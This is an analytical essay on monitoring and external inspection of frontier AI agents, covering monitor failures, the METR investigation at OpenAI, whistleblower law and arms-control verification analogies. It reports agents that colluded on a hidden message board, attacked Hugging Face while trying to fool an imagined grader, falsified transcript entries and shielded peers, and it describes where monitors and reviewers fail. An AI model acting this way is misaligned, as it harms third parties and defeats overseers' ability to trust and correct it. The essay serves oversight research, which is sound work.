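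Anthropic's other experiments suggest a remedy. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that read the results of its actions without the earlier context were much more likely than the original to treat those results as evidence of a real system. A company could therefore have one monitor assess the agent's actions without seeing its explanation, and another assess the explanation. A disagreement would be a good reason for a person to look. Anthropic says it is working on making its offline monitors more robust, but hasn't reported a test of this arrangement.

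OpenAI reports better results. Customers who use its coding agent, Codex, can turn on "auto-review", in which a second model examines any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. The company also believes its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

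OpenAI's filters for customers' requests would also have flagged the high-risk output in the hacking test. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the filters are meant to stop models from hacking and hacking was the assigned task. They would presumably have flagged many agents that stayed within the rules. Companies switch such filters off in these tests because they would interfere with the work. The same objection applies to the Fable 5 filters in Anthropic's test. A useful monitor for a hacking test has to distinguish an attack on the permitted target from an attack on somebody else.

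All tests of this kind make the monitor look better than it is. The companies built or revised several of these monitors after July, when they knew what had gone wrong. They could hardly avoid designing for it, just as the data company that listed possible terrorists after September 11 already knew who the hijackers were. Anthropic writes that its pre-release tests now cover these incidents but did not beforehand, and that other gaps probably remain.

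The number of incidents is also tiny, and Anthropic's three all came from tests with the same configuration error. Less obvious misconduct isn't in the sample because nobody has found it. Replaying only bad transcripts also can't measure false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score.

Nor does a replay test the staff who receive the alert, and at OpenAI in June they let the run continue.

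Because of these biases, a failure is stronger evidence than a success. The offline monitor missed Mythos 5 even though its designers knew about the incident, so it would probably miss similar cases that nobody has described yet.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by testing on other material. OpenAI also uses simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Its March monitor scored perfectly on one test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, although OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real use. Auditing current traffic is the most useful addition because it can reveal misconduct that no designer has thought of.

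### METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it wrote that the evidence could still support "very low". METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

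The distinction matters because models' capabilities are sure to increase. A company can improve its monitors as its models improve, but if it relies instead on limits on what its models can do, it has to keep checking whether those limits still hold.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. A company's report of low risk is little evidence that the risk is low if the company would have reported the same when the risk was high. Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

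METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report, so the reviewers did not test the monitors or read a sample of transcripts themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions. The Risk Report covers the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic built its live classifier for evaluations, so METR's criticism doesn't necessarily apply to the newer system.

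In its account of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. But it found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with each other or tried to hide evidence. It considers the behaviour seen in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where customers don't ask the model to conduct a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. In August it suggested that its earlier work on flawed training tasks may have prevented worse incidents.

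Anthropic and METR therefore agree on the rating but differ on how much evidence supports it. The failure of the offline monitor on Mythos 5 supports METR's side, because one of Anthropic's newer methods would have classified a case of serious misconduct as harmless. The failure doesn't show that the risk was high.

### The person who gets the alert

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can handle, particularly since many came from OpenAI's own tests. Those tests may also help the reviewers, since people who rarely see a true case become worse at recognising one.

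The August rules make the job harder. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 7,500 words in that time, but a single run can contain millions of words of reasoning and output. The responders, who see the software's verdict first, therefore have to rely on its selection and summary of the evidence.

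OpenAI's rule makes up for some of this by requiring staff to pause the run when they are unsure, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. Whether the rule lasts will depend on how many alerts are false. If most are, the pauses will delay expensive research needlessly, and staff will be tempted to declare alerts false more quickly.

Anthropic has already found people making that mistake in a different setting. By the spring of 2026, it was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and each task a monitor flagged needed a human decision. It froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of the tasks in use for problems such as opportunities to cheat. But Anthropic says reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.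 It is also trying to make the monitors more precise, which should help more, because reviewers who get fewer false flags have less reason to expect the next one to be false.

Ordinary users review agents too. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run certain commands, and the user approves or refuses. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93 percent of these requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless. The overall rate doesn't show how often users approve harmful requests, which is what matters. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a user who approves every harmful request and one who refuses them all would have overall approval rates only one percentage point apart, provided they treated the other requests alike.

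Someone who approves nearly every request is likely to stop reading them closely. Many users also let the agent act without asking. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to supervising the agent more generally, which works if the user is watching when something goes wrong.

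OpenAI's auto-review and similar filters in Claude Code check many of the actions that users would otherwise have to approve themselves. OpenAI's system either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. Because there are fewer requests and a larger share of them deserve attention, users will probably consider each one more carefully. But they are not asked about harmful actions that the software classifies as safe.

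### From alert to halt

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders needed five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced by November 2026, that is meant to make the shutdown itself much faster. It connects every job that runs a model on OpenAI's research computers, including training, evaluation and data processing. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. It is designed to keep working when other systems fail, and the models stop if it fails.

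The 35 seconds are counted from the decision. Under the August rules, the system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if these targets are met, a run could continue for about an hour after the problem is detected. That is a great improvement on July, but agents can do a lot in that time. If the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed were spread evenly over the 58 hours of the intrusion, the agents took about 300 an hour.

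OpenAI has also tried to reduce the number of incidents its monitors have to catch. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, only a month after the company announced its stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A model must also pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release.

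Anthropic's live classifier acts without waiting for a person when it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to break out of a test. It blocks the action before the agent can carry it out, ends the task and then alerts a person. Because every false alarm ends a legitimate run, such a system needs a much lower false positive rate than one that only sends a message. For broader or more ambiguous misconduct, both companies still leave the decision to people, although OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

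## Inspectors on the premises, interviews and insiders

Most of what the public knows about monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. To check it, an outsider has to visit the company and question its staff, or hear from an employee who thinks something is wrong. These visits, interviews and employee reports are the closest AI oversight comes to HUMINT, although visitors so far have spent much of their time reviewing transcripts.

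### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on the premises, but spent six days there over three visits because the data kept turning out to be incomplete.

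According to METR, the inspectors started their first visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received another 200 or so, but they did not get the full contents of the agents' message board until late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On the second visit, they took a random sample of messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the selected transcripts held about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

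For the third visit OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time a simple search had picked out every agent that had used the board, so nobody had to judge which transcripts were relevant. The investigators repeated their test on the combined set of about 1,300 and identified the author of 99 messages out of 100. With one miss in 100, up to about 5 percent of the authors could still be missing, far fewer than 70 percent. If the investigators had left after two days, they would have based their report on a small part of the evidence.

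The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together. One researcher mentioned that the agents' training had sometimes included working with other agents. This might explain why the agents were so quick to follow requests from strangers on the board, and an investigator with only the transcripts could easily have missed it. But the investigators couldn't pursue the lead because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the agents' training.

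### The imaginary grader

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they found a way to produce the secret strings that would count as proof of success. They did not submit them, because they had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They then put enormous effort into fooling this grader, and the attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to learn how the grader worked.

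The grader did not exist, and OpenAI's scoring software never read the transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks with the strings they already had.

These agents expected someone to read their transcripts, and this led them into more serious misconduct, not the better behavior companies might hope for. This is only one incident, and the agents were worried about an automated grader, not people. A search of all the transcripts found no attempts to disguise the chain of thought, although a grader with the full transcript could have read it. That result is encouraging for monitoring that relies on the chain of thought, at least for models like these.

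Other agents were poor informants. The investigators searched the transcripts for any agent that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. Between three and six briefly considered it, but none did. The agents generally recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help what they called their peers.

The investigators could also reconstruct how the agents organised themselves. One agent with a large budget sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work from it, sometimes through other agents. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances, because the results would help the rest. A single transcript might show only a small job done for another agent, so the investigators had to link the transcripts through the messages to see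 the project's scale.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August, drawing partly on this investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models. METR's report quotes the agents repeatedly, which lets outsiders judge whether the agents misunderstood their task or knew they were breaking the rules.

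### Reading 1,300 transcripts with AI

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only a million, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for a single transcript. All 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. They also made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But it says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI.

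The investigators checked what they could by hand, which was difficult because a message or a line of reasoning often made no sense without its context. For example, until the third visit they thought a recurring word on the board referred to a project phase, when it was actually the name of an agent.

About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were also using a model to read evidence about its own misconduct. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have. Another developer's model would have had less reason to protect these agents, but OpenAI would have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers, like the one Hugging Face used after the attack, would have avoided both problems, but it might have been worse at interpreting the transcripts.

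Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its virtual machine had been reset. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators at OpenAI could not question the main model or run it again, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This seriously limited the investigation, because they could read the agents' explanations for their actions but couldn't test those explanations. Anthropic changed its explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour only after it reran parts of the transcript with different evidence.

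### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed anything, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

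OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed some details of how the main model was trained, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. The private version had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In return, METR could describe the terms and say whether any important information was missing. It reported that nothing else important to its conclusions had been removed.

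These terms give a company a lot of control over an investigation of its own conduct. METR writes that it was conscious that developers might stop inviting outsiders, and that this influenced its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions on the seven questions. It took no payment apart from the free credit, and it believes that OpenAI's openness set a strong precedent.

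It would be easy to dismiss this as an excuse, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes.

The investigation could not have happened without OpenAI's consent. But readers can't tell which passages METR softened, and an inspector who hopes to be invited back has the same reason to be tactful every time, which an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, has since argued in a personal capacity that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify and the field has no settled way to measure the risk (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). If that is right, an outsider's verdict is less useful than the evidence behind it, and redactions do more damage.

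METR had asked for much broader access on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, under which companies would track incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. They would try to trace the behaviour to its origin in training and judge whether the company's remedy would work. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would also retrain a model without parts of the data to test whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

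Even complete access may not produce an answer. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It found that the bias had not increased during training, and that adding more training tasks aimed at alignment reduced it. An outside team might do no better, but it could report whether Anthropic had looked in the right places.

### Longer stays and their conditions

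Anthropic's agreement with METR on its own four incidents is more generous. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents yet.

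METR also worked inside Anthropic on a different question, how much AI has sped up the company's research, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. That is roughly 138 working days, compared with 18 at OpenAI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

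More time on the premises did not give the public more of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

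In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see it and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

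Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its announcement of the pilot.

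There is a good argument for letting outsiders in this early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered them.

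Critics object mainly to the restrictions on talking to employees. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to speak to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

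If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management therefore can't take it to Apollo without management finding out. In Iraq, by contrast, phones probably helped the coalition because residents could inform without their neighbours noticing.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo can still use interviews to decide what to investigate. If an engineer mentions a disabled alert, for example, Apollo can look for it in the logs. But the rule works badly for facts that were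 never logged, which are the ones interviews are most needed for.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. It does at least give better access to models than the summer's investigation did. METR will be able to run versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run.

### Employees who speak up

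On 9 October 2026, five weeks before it announced this programme, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

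Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about what staff may tell an evaluator and enforce it more strictly against people who embarrass it. Outsiders can't tell without knowing what the three told METR and what the rules allowed. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Whatever the truth, former colleagues who aren't sure what they may say will probably tell evaluators less.

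California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects AI whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

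The act does not protect disclosures to METR, so a researcher who told METR something true and alarming would have to rely on other laws for protection. The threshold is also high. The best time to speak up about OpenAI's agents leaving each other notes on a server was in May, but an engineer who learned of it then would have had trouble arguing that it posed a catastrophic risk.

The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader. It has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. They can go straight to the authorities, and they can go public if the authorities fail to act or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger. But they have to be reporting a breach of the law, and much of the worrying behaviour of AI agents doesn't break any law. It is also unclear how much the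 directive would help somebody whose contract is with a company in San Francisco.

### Satellites and inspectors

Arms control has a longer record of combining technical monitoring with inspection, and Iraq shows how each can fail alone. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly sent inspectors to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and they reported nothing wrong. They saw only what Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked secretly in other buildings on the same site. American satellites photographed a large uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya, but analysts did not understand what it was for.

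After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. A defector told the Americans about Iraq's calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, and satellite pictures showed Iraqis moving heavy equipment between sites. In June inspectors went to a base near Fallujah, where guards refused to let them in. Some inspectors climbed a tower and saw lorries leaving by another gate. The team chased the lorries and photographed the calutrons while guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the next month.

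The defector explained what the machines were, and the satellites helped show where they had gone. Iraq could have denied both, but the inspectors' photographs were much harder to deny.

Insiders can also mislead. Before the 2003 Iraq war, an Iraqi known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories, and American officials repeated the story in public. In February 2003, UN inspectors visited the site he had named and found no trace of what he had described. He later admitted he had made it up. The inspectors also had the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but many of the scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, presumably because they feared what their government would think they had said.

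Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, divided the work more neatly between satellites and inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Each side watched the other with satellites, and the treaty forbade interference with them. But the Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled a banned missile, the SS-20, and was still making a legal one, the SS-25, with a similar first stage. Satellites could not show which missile was inside a closed canister, so American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and checked what left the gate, eventually with an X-ray machine.

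Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't count the warheads on a missile. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, each side declared the number of warheads on its missiles, and the other side's inspectors could choose a missile and check. They could make up to ten such inspections a year. If a country had hidden extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the inspectors chose at random, the chance of catching it within a year would have been

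*1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent*

METR used the same principle at OpenAI when it picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. In both cases the inspected party supplies the records, and the inspector chooses which to test.

Unlike satellites, though, inspectors need the other side's cooperation. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026, but both countries still have their satellites.

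### Checking an agreement on AI

If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, they would face a similar problem. A large data centre is easy to see from above and uses a lot of electricity, but neither its roof nor its power consumption reveals what its chips are computing.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a division of labour close to New START's. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and compare them with the records. They could also repeat short stretches of training to check that the records were genuine. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's registered chips, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of including at least one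 from that run, by the same formula as for reading transcripts at random.

Hardware telemetry would cover most routine checks. Inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the chips in the building matched the register. They could also interview engineers separately about what a run was for and compare the answers.

Random sampling fails if a country keeps chips off the register. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) therefore includes methods that don't need the suspected country's permission, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people,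 including whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology has not yet been built or tested against a determined cheat.

But the human approaches work less well when fewer people know the secret. Suppose that a hidden project employs 200 people and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, the probability falls to 18 percent. The agents could in principle report the project, but none of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board reported anything.
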